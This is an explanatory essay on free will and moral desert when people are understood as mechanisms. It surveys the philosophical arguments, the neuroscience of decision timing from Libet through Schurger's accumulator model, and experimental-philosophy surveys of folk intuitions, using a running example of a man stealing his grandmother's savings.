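# Free Will and Desert When People Are Understood as Mechanisms

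## What are free will and desert, and why might a mechanistic picture of people threaten them?

Free will, in the sense that bears on praise and blame, is the control over an action that a person needs to be morally responsible for it. Desert is the thanks or reward people are owed for acting well, and the blame or punishment they are owed for acting badly. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether people can have such control if their choices follow from earlier causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the Stoic Chrysippus held that choices are "up to us" even though causes determine every one of them, while Alexander of Aphrodisias answered that a free agent can do or not do what he in fact does.

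Suppose Martin, who is thirty and has gambling debts, keeps his grandmother's bank card so that he can do her shopping. One evening he uses it to withdraw her savings from a cash machine. In everyday terms, he knew the money was not his, thought of asking his brother for a loan, was too proud to ask, and took it. He could have asked, and he deserves his family's anger and perhaps a court's sentence. His act also has a causal history. Martin inherited genes that made him somewhat impulsive, grew up with a father who gambled, and learned early to hide losses. This past had shaped his brain by the time a creditor's message set off the neural activity that led his fingers to type the PIN.

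The causal history can include every event, including Martin's hesitation and his thought of his brother, as activity in his brain. But it contains no moment at which he might equally have gone home, given everything up to then, and nothing in it amounts to his deserving anything. Perhaps the causal history is missing something, or perhaps everyday talk of choice and blame never required more than such a history can include.

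### The main positions

People have used "free will" to name several different powers. In *Free Will*, Pereboom distinguishes four: the ability to act or refrain, the ability to act without being determined by causes beyond one's control, the ability to respond to reasons, and the control that moral responsibility requires. He chooses among them by asking which would divide the parties to the debate. Almost everyone agrees that people can respond to reasons, so defining free will that way would leave nothing to debate. Many philosophers hold that free will does not require freedom from determining causes, so that definition does not work either. The control that responsibility requires is the best choice for a debate about blame, because it leaves open whether that control includes the ability to do otherwise.

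Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every later event. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Libertarians (the name has no link to the political view) are incompatibilists who believe that people do have free will, and therefore that some choices are undetermined. Hard determinists are incompatibilists who accept determinism and conclude that nobody has free will.

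Free will skepticism is the view that no one has the free will needed for a certain kind of desert, or that we have no good reason to think anyone does. Few skeptics today are hard determinists, because physics has not settled whether determinism is true. Pereboom contrasts David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, in which hidden variables make everything determinate, with the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber theory, in which particles change state by chance. Skeptics now usually argue that people lack free will whether or not determinism is true. Pereboom's version of skepticism, hard incompatibilism, holds that determinism and the kinds of indeterminism we have reason to believe in both rule out this kind of desert.

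### Basic desert

The desert in question is basic desert. On Pereboom's definition, someone who knowingly does wrong deserves blame or punishment that he would experience as painful or harmful, just for having done so. The justification does not depend on good consequences or on any agreement about rules. People deserve praise and reward for good acts in the same way.

Pereboom isolates the idea of basic desert with a case he derives from Kant. A man on a remote island murders everyone else there, and his hatred is so ingrained that he will never reform. Punishing him would protect and deter no one, and there is no society left whose rules he could have agreed to. Many people still feel that he deserves to suffer. If they are right, the desert must be basic, since no other ground for it remains.

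Desert can also be non-basic. Pereboom cites John Rawls's two-level account of punishment, in which a judge looks only at what the defendant did and can sincerely say "he deserves two years," while the institution of punishment as a whole, including this way of judging, is justified by its future good effects.

Caruso and Pereboom explain in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* that two other kinds of responsibility do not require desert. An act is attributable to someone when it shows who that person is. Albert Einstein told an interviewer in 1929 that he did not believe in free will and claimed credit for nothing, but we can call him an exceptionally original thinker without supposing that he deserved praise for it. A person is answerable for an act when it is connected to his capacity to weigh reasons, so that others can fairly ask "Why did you decide to do that?" and perhaps then ask for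 an apology. Martin's theft may show that he is proud and secretive, and his brother may demand an explanation, but neither point settles whether Martin deserves to suffer for it. Skeptics instead deny accountability, the kind of responsibility that justifies resentment and punishment, insofar as it involves basic desert.

### The consequence argument

The best-known argument for incompatibilism is the consequence argument. Van Inwagen (1975) gave a version in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* in which a judge can spare a condemned criminal by raising his hand at a time T. The judge deliberates calmly, free of pressure, drugs and hypnosis, and leaves his hand down. P₀ is a proposition giving the complete state of the world at some instant before the judge's birth, P is the proposition giving its state at T, and L is the conjunction of all the laws of physics. To "make a proposition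 false" is to bring about conditions sufficient for its falsity.

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. Had the judge raised his hand at T, P would have been false.
3. If so, then a judge who could have raised his hand could have made P false.
4. If he could have made P false, and P₀ with L entails P, then he could have made "P₀ and L" false.
5. If he could have made "P₀ and L" false, he could have made L false.
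6. He could not have made L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, the judge could not have raised his hand.

The first four premises follow from definitions or simple logic, so 5 and 6 are the ones that need defending. Van Inwagen supports premise 5 with the fixity of the past. He can make "The Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and van Inwagen never visits Alaska" false only by visiting Alaska, because he cannot change the Armada's defeat. For premise 6, he imagines a physicist who could build an accelerator that would drive protons faster than light, but never builds it. Van Inwagen argues that even if nothing ever travels faster than light, that truth would not be a law, because no one has the power to make a law false.

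David Lewis's 1981 reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) treats as the central compatibilist answer, distinguishes two abilities the judge might have. The weak ability is to do something such that, if he did it, some law would have been broken. The strong ability is to do something that would itself break a law or cause one to be broken. The strong ability is absurd, but compatibilists need and claim only the weak one. On the weak reading, they reject premise 6, because if the judge had raised his hand, a small departure from the actual laws would have occurred shortly before his decision. On the strong reading, premise 6 is true but premise 5 is false. Although raising his hand would contradict "P₀ and L", which together entail that the hand stays down, it would not itself break any law.

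The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a gap in Lewis's reply with an agoraphobic man named Luke. Luke will go outside only if he chooses to, and his phobia makes that choice impossible, so he seems unable to go outside. To act otherwise, the judge in a deterministic world also needs something he cannot produce, either a different past or different laws. A compatibilist must explain why the judge is able to act and Luke is not. The usual explanation is that the judge's choice depends on his reasons, while Luke's phobia stops his choice from depending on his reasons. Incompatibilists reply that the judge has a real ability only if he could use it with the past and the laws exactly as they are.

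Van Inwagen later restated the argument with an operator N, where "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. His rule Beta allows one to infer Nq from Np and N(if p then q). No one has a choice about the past or the laws, so if determinism is true, no one has a choice about any act. In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta wrongly implies that if no one has a choice about p, and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about "p and q". Suppose nobody tossed a fair coin. No one could have made it land heads, and no one could have made it land tails, but anyone nearby could have made "it lands neither heads nor tails" false by tossing it. Van Inwagen conceded the point and changed the operator to mean that no one can do anything such that, if she did it, p might be false. *How to Make Beta Better* defends his new version as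 logically valid. Even if it is valid, Lewis would reject the premise that the laws fall under the new operator.

Neither side has a conclusive argument. Compatibilists have to accept that people can do things they would have done only if the past or the laws of nature had been different, but this doesn't commit them to saying that people can work miracles.

### Frankfurt's case and the turn to sourcehood

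If the consequence argument succeeds, no one in a deterministic world can do otherwise. To conclude that no one in such a world is responsible, we also need the principle of alternate possibilities, on which a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. This principle seems to lie behind everyday excuses such as "I had no choice".

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, offered a counterexample. Jones is deciding whether to tell a lie. Black wants him to lie and can control his decision, but prefers not to intervene unnecessarily, so he will step in only if Jones is about to decide to tell the truth. Jones decides to lie for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. It seems that Jones could not have avoided lying, yet he is as much to blame as if Black had never existed. Frankfurt argues that some conditions make an act unavoidable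 without bringing it about, as Black's readiness to intervene does here.

Most compatibilists found this convincing, but most incompatibilists did not. Some critics point out that something is still up to Jones, even if it is only whether he begins to decide in a way that would make Black intervene. Defenders reply that this "flicker of freedom" is too slight to be the basis of his responsibility. Kadri Vihvelin objects that Black could take away Jones's ability to do otherwise but never does, so Jones keeps it.

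The case still changed the debate. If alternatives do not matter, responsibility depends on how the act actually came about, and a compatibilist can grant van Inwagen's conclusion without giving up blame. Incompatibilists who accept Frankfurt's verdict can draw on his own diagnosis to reply. Black plays no part in producing the lie, whereas in a deterministic world the conditions that make an act unavoidable also produce it, and they reach back to before the agent's birth. These incompatibilists therefore appeal to sourcehood, the requirement that a responsible person be the origin of his action and not merely a link in such a chain of causes. In his four-case argument, Pereboom defends this requirement by comparing people whose actions have ordinary deterministic causes with people whom neuroscientists have manipulated.

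Compatibilists answer that an act can be a person's own because it comes from his reasons and values, whatever produced them. They add that it would be no easier to be the ultimate source of one's acts if determinism were false. If Martin's choice has no sufficient cause, he seems to have no more control over it than over the spin of a roulette wheel in his head.

### Determined choices, idle decisions and mechanisms

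"It was all just his brain" can express at least three worries. One is determinism. Martin deliberated, and his decision moved his hand, but earlier events made that decision inevitable. The worry doesn't require strict determinism. Pereboom observes that if people's actions were all 99.9 percent probable given their causes, they would technically be undetermined, but this would make little practical difference.

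A different worry is that conscious decisions don't affect what people do. If so, Martin's hand would have typed the digits whatever he decided. Baron d'Holbach, an eighteenth-century determinist, came close to this view when he compared a human being to a swimmer carried along by a current whether he consents or not. Determinism does not imply that decisions have no effect, and philosophers call the mistake of thinking that it does "bypassing." If Martin's decision was a cause of the theft, then without it he would, other things being equal, have left the money alone, even if the decision had causes of its own. Whether conscious decisions affect what people do is partly an empirical question, and some neuroscientists have claimed that experiments on the timing of brain activity bear on it.

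The last worry is that people are nothing but mechanisms, so that there is no Martin over and above the cells that make him up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this claim is independent of determinism, since nonphysical minds could obey deterministic laws and a wholly physical world could be indeterministic. Decisions can still have effects if people are mechanisms, because a decision may be a pattern of neural activity, with whatever effects that activity has. Some philosophers argue that certain forms of physicalism leave mental states with no causal role, but that takes a further argument about how mental and physical causes are related. Mechanism most directly threatens the view that a responsible agent must stand outside the chain of events and start new ones. Roderick Chisholm held this view, and called each of us "a prime mover unmoved".

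### Keeping, revising or dropping the concepts

Someone who comes to believe that Martin's causal history fully explains what he did can respond in three ways. Retention keeps a concept as it is. On this view, Martin had free will and deserves blame, because neither ever required his actions to be uncaused. Revision keeps the concept but changes its content. Caruso and Pereboom place Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas near this option, since both would still say that wrongdoers deserve blame but would justify the whole practice by its good effects. Elimination means no longer applying the concept to anyone.

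The choice need not be the same for every concept. Caruso and Pereboom eliminate basic desert but keep answerability, which they justify by forward-looking aims such as reconciliation and the moral improvement of wrongdoers. They also keep civil liability. Martin's grandmother could claim her money back from him even if he deserved no suffering, because her claim is based on her rights and on his having caused the loss.

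Most professional philosophers favor compatibilism. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, 1,758 of whom answered the question on free will. PhilPapers' results page, *Free will*, also compares answers from similar groups of departments in 2009 and 2020.

| Accept or lean towards | All respondents, 2020 | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 |
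|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |

The remaining respondents were undecided, combined views or rejected the options. Only about 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, so the shares are approximate. The question also didn't measure support for basic desert, because it offered "compatibilism" without saying which kind of responsibility free will is supposed to support. A philosopher who thinks blame is deserved only because blaming does good could choose that answer, and so could one who thinks the island murderer ought to suffer.

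## What does neuroscience show about how people decide?

Martin would say that he typed his grandmother's PIN because he had decided to take the money. If his brain began the movement before he was aware of deciding, the decision may have come too late to make any difference. Neuroscientists have been trying since the 1980s to find out which comes first. Their results bear mainly on the worry that conscious decisions have no effect on what people do, and much less on determinism or mechanism.

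### Libet's experiment

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in voltage at the scalp that begins a second or more before people move at a time of their own choosing. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) compared its onset with the moment people became aware of wanting to move.

Five students each watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, they flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. A few seconds later, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of "wanting" to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential. The readiness potential of a single movement is too faint to pick out from the brain's other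 electrical activity, so Libet and colleagues lined up the recordings of 40 movements at the moment of muscle activity and averaged them.

| Event | Average time before muscle activity |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, when students had planned some of the movements | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series where every movement felt spontaneous | 535 ms |
| Reported awareness of wanting to move | about 200 ms |
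| Reported awareness of actually moving | about 85 ms |

For these spontaneous movements, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the students reported wanting to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts to initiate such acts unconsciously. Haggard and Libet later explained that the intention could have started the brain's preparation only if it came first. If it came after the onset of the readiness potential, "conscious free will cannot exist", because the intention must be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause.

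That conclusion doesn't follow even if the timings are right, because an intention can have both causes and effects, like a domino in the middle of a row. The order of events shows at most that the intention did not start the process.

Libet and colleagues were more cautious in 1983. They noted that a person still had 150 to 200 milliseconds to consciously veto the movement, and some students reported urges they had suppressed. They also wrote that their evidence did not rule out conscious control of acts that follow deliberation. *The performance of mind* (2026) adds that the students had consciously decided to move when they agreed to the task, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

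The clock is another weak point. Libet and colleagues tested it by giving the students faint pulses on the skin at unpredictable times, and the students reported them about 50 milliseconds too early on average. That error is much smaller than the 350-millisecond gap, but nobody can check a reported intention against a known time. The students even reported moving before their muscles became active. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) reviews more than a century of experiments with such clocks and shows that attention, practice and the pointer's speed shift people's reports.

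### Predicting choices from brain scans

The students in Libet's experiment chose only when to move. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues also let people choose between two buttons. Fourteen people lay in a scanner that measures blood flow in the brain, watched a stream of letters, and pressed the left or right button when they felt the urge. They then indicated which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The researchers trained a computer program to guess the choice from patterns of brain activity.

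Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, and in the parietal cortex carried information about the choice up to seven seconds before people reported deciding. The scans measured blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, so Soon and colleagues estimate that the activity began up to ten seconds before the reported decision. The Psychologist reports that activity in a movement area also predicted when people would press the button, up to five seconds ahead.

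The program guessed the button correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. We would expect this if early brain activity made people slightly more likely to press one button, but it is far from reading off a decision the brain has already made. Lages and Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program could do about as well using only a person's previous button presses, because people who try to choose at random tend to fall into patterns. The scanning team also said, in a press release carried by idw, that they did not know where the final decision was made or whether a person could still reverse it.

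### How random drift can look like a build-up

Libet's interpretation assumes that the readiness potential begins when the brain starts preparing a particular movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that there may be no such beginning. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system wanders up and down, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. At each small step of time Δt, the activity x changes by

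Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a constant push toward moving, included because the participant has agreed to move fairly soon. The leak, k, pulls activity back down, more strongly the higher it is. The last term is noise, where ξ is a new random number at each step and c sets the size of its effect. Schurger and colleagues used I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, activity would settle at I/k, or 0.22, and the person would never move. The push brings activity close to the threshold, and the noise determines when it crosses.

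If we run this model a thousand times and line up the runs at the moment each one crosses the threshold, every run is at 0.298 at that moment, because that is how we picked it. Activity changes gradually, so most runs were already close to the threshold a tenth of a second earlier. Several seconds earlier, they were scattered around a lower level, some rising and some falling. The average of all the runs is therefore nearly flat at first and then curves up to the threshold, even though nothing special happened in any single run at the point where the curve starts to rise. Activity also often climbs toward the threshold and sinks back, but those climbs have little effect on the average, because researchers line up recordings on movements and no movement followed them.

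A share price that moves at random would show the same pattern. If we took every time such a price first reached $100 and averaged the prices from the weeks before, we would see a steady rise and might wrongly conclude that traders had been preparing for the price to reach that level.

Libet and colleagues considered a random-walk model in 1983, but objected that something would still have to bias the walk when the readiness potential began, so the brain would still have initiated the act unconsciously. This objection doesn't apply to Schurger's model, in which the push toward moving is the same throughout the trial and nothing changes at the potential's apparent onset. Schurger and colleagues suggest calling only the crossing of the threshold a decision. They place it about 150 milliseconds before the button press, and their participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds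 before it on average. On this account, there is no long gap between the brain's decision and the person's awareness of it.

Two results support the model. Schurger and colleagues chose its settings to match how long people waited before moving, and with those settings it also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in 14 people almost exactly. They also interrupted 13 people with clicks at random times, having told them to press the button as soon as they heard one. The model predicts that people will respond fastest when their constantly drifting brain activity happens to be near the threshold. The fastest third of responses did follow a slow negative drift that began well before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for a click they did not expect.

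Schurger and colleagues say that this shows what the readiness potential could be, but does not prove it. Other evidence suggests that brain activity before movement has more structure than this simple model gives it. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022) reports that activity across the cortex predicted, three to five seconds ahead, when mice would pull a lever. In people, part of the drift may come from the body. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, describe earlier findings that people tend to press the button while breathing out. But in their preregistered experiment with 78 people, numbing the hand with cold water had no effect on when people decided or moved.

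### Decisions that matter

Flexing a wrist for no reason is an odd model for Martin's theft of a grandmother's savings, because he had reasons for and against it and we blame him for how he responded to them. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared arbitrary choices with deliberate ones. On each trial, 18 people saw the names of two charities and pressed a key to choose one. In deliberate trials, the key determined which charity might receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, each charity might receive $500 whichever key they pressed.

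People took 2.3 seconds on average to make deliberate choices and 1.0 second to make arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 percent of the time, and their arbitrary choices 52 percent, which is close to chance. A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices, but Maoz and colleagues found none reliably different from zero before the deliberate ones. The accumulator model can explain the difference, because when someone cares more about one charity, her values drive the choice and noise has little effect.

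The evidence that no readiness potential at all preceded the deliberate choices was weaker than the headline result suggests. The first statistical test was inconclusive, and only further analyses favored a complete absence. Later experiments have not settled the matter. In *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*, Pech, Caspar and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people to choose between two options by squeezing a handgrip. Some choices earned money and others did not. The researchers expected the readiness potential to be the same or smaller before the rewarded choices, but it was larger. Making the rewarded choices harder to work out made no difference.

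People also squeezed harder when they could win money. Earlier research had linked greater effort to a larger readiness potential, so effort may explain some of the increase. Pech and colleagues list three further studies that found no significant difference between meaningful and meaningless choices. In one, people gave moral judgments that they falsely believed courts would use. In another, people jumped from one meter or, with a bungee cord, from 192 meters.

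We therefore cannot say that important decisions lack a readiness potential. We also cannot assume that findings about idle finger movements apply to decisions like Martin's, the kind for which people blame one another.

### Interrupting people to ask what they intend

If the readiness potential marked the start of an intention, people interrupted during it should tend to say they were preparing to move. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) tested this in *Probing for intentions* with 24 students and analyzed the brain activity of 20 of them. The students pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On some trials a tone sounded before they pressed it, and they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move.

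Earlier experiments of this kind had found a readiness potential before people answered "yes". Gavenas and colleagues suspected that those results included trials on which the person could no longer stop, so they separated out the trials on which students pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone despite the instruction. A readiness potential preceded these failures to stop. In the remaining trials, activity before the tone was the same whether students answered "yes" or "no", and the data were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

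This counts against the idea that the early readiness potential is a conscious intention forming, and against the idea that it marks an unconscious decision people can detect when asked. Gavenas and colleagues simulated several explanations, and the one that fit best combined Schurger's drifting activity with the assumption that people judge whether they were preparing by whether activity keeps rising just after the tone.

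The simulations assume that people base their answers on the activity behind the readiness potential. If people use some other signal, all the models predict the result that Gavenas and colleagues observed. That signal could be a brain rhythm over the motor cortex. The rhythm was weaker before the tone when students said they had been preparing, though one of the two statistical tests of this difference was inconclusive.

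Predicting movements from the readiness potential is also harder than its early onset suggests. Gavenas and colleagues cite an attempt to predict spontaneous movements from scalp recordings. The predictions came only about 0.62 seconds before the movement on average, with 78 percent accuracy.

### Is the feeling of deciding an illusion?

The social psychologist Daniel Wegner gave a different argument that conscious decisions don't cause actions. In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), he held that the feeling of willing an action is an inference. People feel that they caused an action when a thought about it came just before, the thought matched the action, and there was no other obvious cause.

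In a 1999 experiment by Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and an accomplice of the experimenters moved a cursor together over pictures of small objects while the participant heard words through headphones. Sometimes the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on an object, such as a swan. Participants rated the stop as more intended when they had heard "swan" one or five seconds earlier than when they had heard it thirty seconds earlier.

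The experiment shows that people can feel they intended something another person did, but not that intentions never cause actions. A participant who is wrong about who stopped the cursor may still usually be right that her intentions move her hand.

There is also direct evidence that conscious plans affect what people do. In 1997, Sheina Orbell and colleagues reported on women who intended to examine their breasts for lumps during the following month. The researchers asked some of them to write down when and where they would do it. All of those women did the examination, compared with 53 percent of the others. On a mechanistic view, a plan is the brain activity underlying it, so the plan made a difference even if that activity, and not the conscious experience of planning, caused the women to act.

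In 1948 B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food at fixed intervals whatever they did, and the birds began to repeat whichever movement they had happened to make just before the food came. In *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, Kansala, Cicek and colleagues (2026) suggest that people might learn the illusion of free will in a similar way. On their account, the brain predicts a movement, the movement follows, and the match is rewarding, so people come to mistake the prediction for control.

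This is a hypothesis, and Kansala and colleagues report no new experiment to test it. They openly assume that actions are determined, and they accept that their model would be unnecessary if people do author their decisions. Their case that consciousness lacks causal power relies on the findings of Libet and Soon, although they acknowledge that the readiness potential may not mark the start of an action. If Schurger is right about the readiness potential, that part of their case is much weaker. Even if people learn the feeling of control from experience, it could still be accurate, just as people learn from experience which switch turns on the kitchen light.

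### Sapolsky's appeal to the whole history of an act

Robert Sapolsky, a Stanford neuroscientist, thinks that arguments about Libet overlook the question that matters, which is where the intention came from. In *Determined* (2023), he compares judging an action by the last few seconds before it to reviewing a film after watching only its ending.

To apply the argument to Martin, we can trace the causes of his theft back through his life. In the seconds before the theft, his intention depended on the state of his brain, which depended on his stress hormones, how he had slept, and how months of debt had changed his brain. Earlier causes include his adolescence, when his frontal cortex was still maturing, his childhood with a father who gambled, his time in the womb, and his genes. The culture that taught him to be ashamed of asking for money took shape before he was born. Martin did not choose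 the earliest of these causes, and each cause helped to produce the next.

Sapolsky challenges defenders of free will to show him a neuron, or a brain, whose activity is independent of this entire history. He argues that neither chaos nor quantum events provide this independence, and that Martin's willpower doesn't either, because his self-control is as much a product of biology and circumstance as anything else about him. He concludes that no one deserves blame or praise. His argument is stronger than Libet's because it doesn't require that decisions have no effect on what people do.

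The best reply is that a person's history can give them control as well as take it away. Martin's past made him impulsive, but it also made him an adult who understood that the money wasn't his, thought of another way to get some, and could often resist temptation. A severe injury to his frontal lobes might have left him without those abilities. Compatibilists say that this difference is what matters for responsibility, and they never claimed that a responsible person needs a neuron unaffected by its past. Sapolsky's conclusion requires the further premise that people control their actions only if they also control whatever gave them that control. This is a version of the sourcehood requirement, and neurobiology can't establish it, because it is a claim about what responsibility requires.

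Sapolsky can answer that it is unfair to blame people for making poor use of abilities they got by luck. That is a serious moral argument, but someone could accept every finding in his book and still reject it.

### Why brain recordings do not establish determinism

Sapolsky's catalog of influences doesn't show that determinism is true either. Most of the findings are about probabilities. Children who suffer violence are more likely to be violent as adults, for example, but most of them do not become violent. Sapolsky expects further research to fill the gaps, and perhaps it will, but a list of influences doesn't rule out some role for chance.

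Brain recordings also cannot establish that determinism is true. Determinism is a claim about the complete state of the world, but an electrode on the scalp measures only the summed activity of huge numbers of neurons, and a scanner measures only blood flow. Researchers have used such measurements to predict simple choices with 60 percent accuracy and the timing of simple movements with 78 percent accuracy. Even 100 percent accuracy in a long experiment would not distinguish determined actions from extremely probable ones.

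Better measurements might remove the errors, so they don't show that the brain is indeterministic. Schurger's model contains random noise, but its success doesn't show this either. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed rule that gives the same sequence from the same starting point. A simulation that uses such numbers is deterministic, and it fits the readiness potential just as well as one that uses true chance would. "Noise" in the model means variation that nobody has explained or predicted. Some libertarians hope to find freedom in that variation, so it matters to them whether it has sufficient causes. To find out, we would have to know whether the physical processes inside neurons are deterministic.

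## Do ordinary people think determinism would rule out free will?

If the processes inside neurons turned out to be deterministic, Martin would lack free will only if incompatibilists are right that determinism rules it out. Incompatibilists often say that ordinary people agree with them. The libertarian Robert Kane wrote in 1999 that "most ordinary people start out as natural incompatibilists" and that it takes clever philosophers to talk them out of it. Compatibilists have made similar claims for their own view. Neither side had checked systematically until Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, surveyed students who had never studied the problem.

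A survey can show which side has more to explain, but not which side is right, because most people could be wrong. If the folk concept of free will, the one people use without philosophical training, is compatible with determinism, incompatibilists need an argument for requiring more. If it isn't, a compatibilist who says that Martin acted freely may be revising the concept while claiming to keep it.

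### The supercomputer and the twins

Nahmias and colleagues avoided the word "determinism" because many people take it to mean the opposite of free will. They asked students to imagine a supercomputer that can deduce the future from the laws of nature and the complete state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 pm on January 26, 2195, and he does. In other versions, Jeremy saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. Most students thought such a computer was impossible, so the researchers asked them to suppose it existed anyway.

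| Jeremy's act | He acted of his own free will | He is blameworthy or praiseworthy | He could have chosen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robs a bank | 76% | 83% | 67% |
| Saves a child | 68% | 88% | 38% |
| Goes jogging | 79% | not asked | 43% |

Each figure comes from a different group of students. The groups had 14 to 22 people each, according to Cova and Kitano's *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (2014). With so few people, any one percentage could easily be off by 15 or 20 points, though nearly all the percentages point the same way on freedom and responsibility.

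The students may have noticed that the computer could predict what Jeremy would do but missed that earlier events made his act inevitable. Nahmias and colleagues therefore described a world in which genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Identical twins, Fred and Barney, grow up in different families, Fred in a selfish one and Barney in a kind one. Each later finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred keeps it and Barney returns it, but each would have done the opposite if he had grown up in the other's home. Of the students asked, 76 percent said that both twins acted of their own free will, 60 percent blamed Fred, and 64 percent praised Barney.

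But 76 percent also said that both twins could have done otherwise. Some may have meant this in the compatibilist sense, that Fred would have returned the wallet if he had cared more about honesty. Others may not have understood that his upbringing determined what he did. Nahmias and colleagues claimed only that most people had not given incompatibilist answers, which is weaker than saying that most people are compatibilists.

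### Universe A

Two years later, Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got the opposite result by asking a more general question. They described Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, right back to the beginning. John's decision to have French fries there, for example, had to happen. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. About 90 percent of participants said our universe is more like B.

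Some participants were then asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 percent said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of this group, 72 percent said Bill was fully morally responsible. With a shorter version of the story, the figure fell to 50 percent, still far above the 14 percent who said that people in Universe A could be fully responsible in general.

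Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill was distorting people's judgment. In a further experiment, some participants read about a man who cheats on his taxes and others about a man who rapes a stranger. In Universe A, 23 percent said the tax cheat could be fully responsible, compared with 64 percent for the rapist. In Universe B, the figures were 89 and 95 percent. Participants seemed to treat determinism as an excuse for the tax cheat much more than for the rapist.

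### The same questions in other countries

Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked 231 students in four places the general question about Universe A. A majority in each place denied responsibility: 75 percent in the United States, 72 percent in India, 68 percent in Colombia and 63 percent in Hong Kong (reported in Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono 2024, *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*).

*For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger study of 5,268 people in 20 countries and 16 languages. Nearly half of them read a story in which a man in a universe like A killed his family with a bomb. Of these readers, 31 percent denied that earlier events had caused the murder, contradicting the story's opening lines. The researchers left those people out of the main analysis.

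The remaining 1,645 participants split almost evenly, with 47 percent saying the murderer acted freely. On scales from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint, they rated his control over the killing at 3.31 on average, his blameworthiness at 4.67 and the punishment he deserved at 5.04. Many people therefore blamed him while doubting that he was free or in control. If free will is the control that responsibility requires, then either people use "free" and "control" for something more demanding, or they are willing to blame someone who lacks that control. The ratings also varied widely, so an average slightly above the midpoint doesn't show a consensus in favor of blame.

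The other participants read a version of Frankfurt's case, in which scientists would have made a man kill his friend but never had to interfere because he did it on his own. More than four in five said he acted freely. In Europe, the Americas and the Middle East, people blamed this killer more than the one in the deterministic universe. In mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, they blamed the two about equally. Hannikainen and colleagues suggest that people in Asia more often explain behavior by circumstances, and so care less about whether someone is the ultimate source of an act. The two stories also differed in length and motive, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being the ultimate source.

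Participants also answered three puzzles that measure reflective thinking by tempting people toward a quick wrong answer. For example, if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes. People who solved more of the puzzles were less inclined to say that the murderer in the deterministic universe was free or blameworthy, and this held in Asia too. The correlations were between 0.10 and 0.17 in size, so puzzle scores account for at most about 3 percent of the variation in people's answers.

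### Anger and the wish to blame

Anger doesn't seem to explain why people hold Bill responsible, since calmer stories mostly don't remove the effect. Adam Feltz and colleagues tried twice to replicate the comparison between the tax cheat and the rapist, and both times most people denied responsibility in both cases. A meta-analysis by Feltz and Florian Cova combined 11 published and 19 unpublished studies and found only a small effect of emotion, much too small to explain the gap between the general question and Bill's story.

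Cova also studied 12 patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia that dulls emotional reactions. They read about Bill and about Jeremy's bank robbery, and they mostly held both men responsible, as did the comparison groups of healthy volunteers and Alzheimer's patients. Twelve patients are too few to rule out a modest effect of emotion, but anger can't be the main reason people blame Bill if people with little anger blame him too.

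Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019), in *Forget the Folk*, propose a different motive. People want to be able to hold wrongdoers responsible, so they call determinism compatible with free will when they need to. Tax cheats and rapists are both wrongdoers, so this account would explain why swapping one for the other made little difference.

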